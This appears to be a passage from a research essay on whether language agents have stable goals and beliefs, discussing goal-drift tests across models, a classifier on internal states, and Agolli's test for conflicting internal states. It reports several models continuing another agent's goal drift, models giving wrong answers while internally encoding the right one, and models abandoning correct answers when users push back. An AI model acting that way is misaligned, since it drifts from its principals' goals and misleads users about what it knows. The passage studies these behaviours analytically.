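A stable goal should also guide the agent in more than one setting, but how firmly a model held to its goal in one test did not reliably predict how firmly it did so in the others. When the standing instructions and a user's message gave conflicting goals, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family. Yet it was among the models that most readily continued another agent's drift. The Gemini models did badly when the instructions conflicted but well when the goal changed. People can be similarly inconsistent, resisting an argument but giving in to a habit.

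Agolli describes a study in which a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal states, was better at detecting the model's wrong answers than the model was when asked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 and the model 0.74. Some models encoded the right answer but consistently gave a wrong one. Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains from the information it uses. If the encoded answer *never* guides what the model says or does, it is like an entry in the hospital robot's map that the planner can never find, and the model may lack the relevant belief even though its behavior looks like a breakdown in an agent that has it.

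Agolli proposes a stricter test. Suppose an agent keeps a conclusion because of an internal signal that its reasoning was sound, but judges in its self-assessment that the conclusion should be rejected because a reliable reviewer has warned against it. Changing only the signal should change whether the agent keeps the conclusion, but not its assessment. Changing only the reviewer's record should change the assessment, while the agent continues to keep conclusions for which the signal is strong. Both results together would be good evidence of two real states in conflict. Agolli does not claim that any existing system has this structure.

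Such a conflict would not have to be a malfunction. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that a reviewer has warned against, of which 900 rest on bad reasoning and 100 on good. The internal signal is present for 45 of the bad ones and 95 of the good ones. Counting each good conclusion kept as a gain of 1 and each bad one as a loss of 1, the three possible policies score as follows:

| Policy | Good conclusions kept | Bad conclusions kept | Score |
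|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

If the agent assesses itself using only the reviewer's record, it will judge all 1,000 conclusions unjustified, but it does best by keeping 140 of them. This supports Sloman's point that conflict between an agent's components can result from a design that serves the agent well.

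With people, a simpler test is often enough, such as whether they are annoyed when they notice a slip. An apology from a language agent is much weaker evidence, because language models tend to abandon even correct answers when a user challenges them. A better test would be to point out one mistake and see what else the agent corrects. If a user mentions one wrong purchase and the agent then sells all its other unsuitable shares unprompted, it probably had the goal and was failing to act on it. If it sells only the shares mentioned, it may just be responding to the message.
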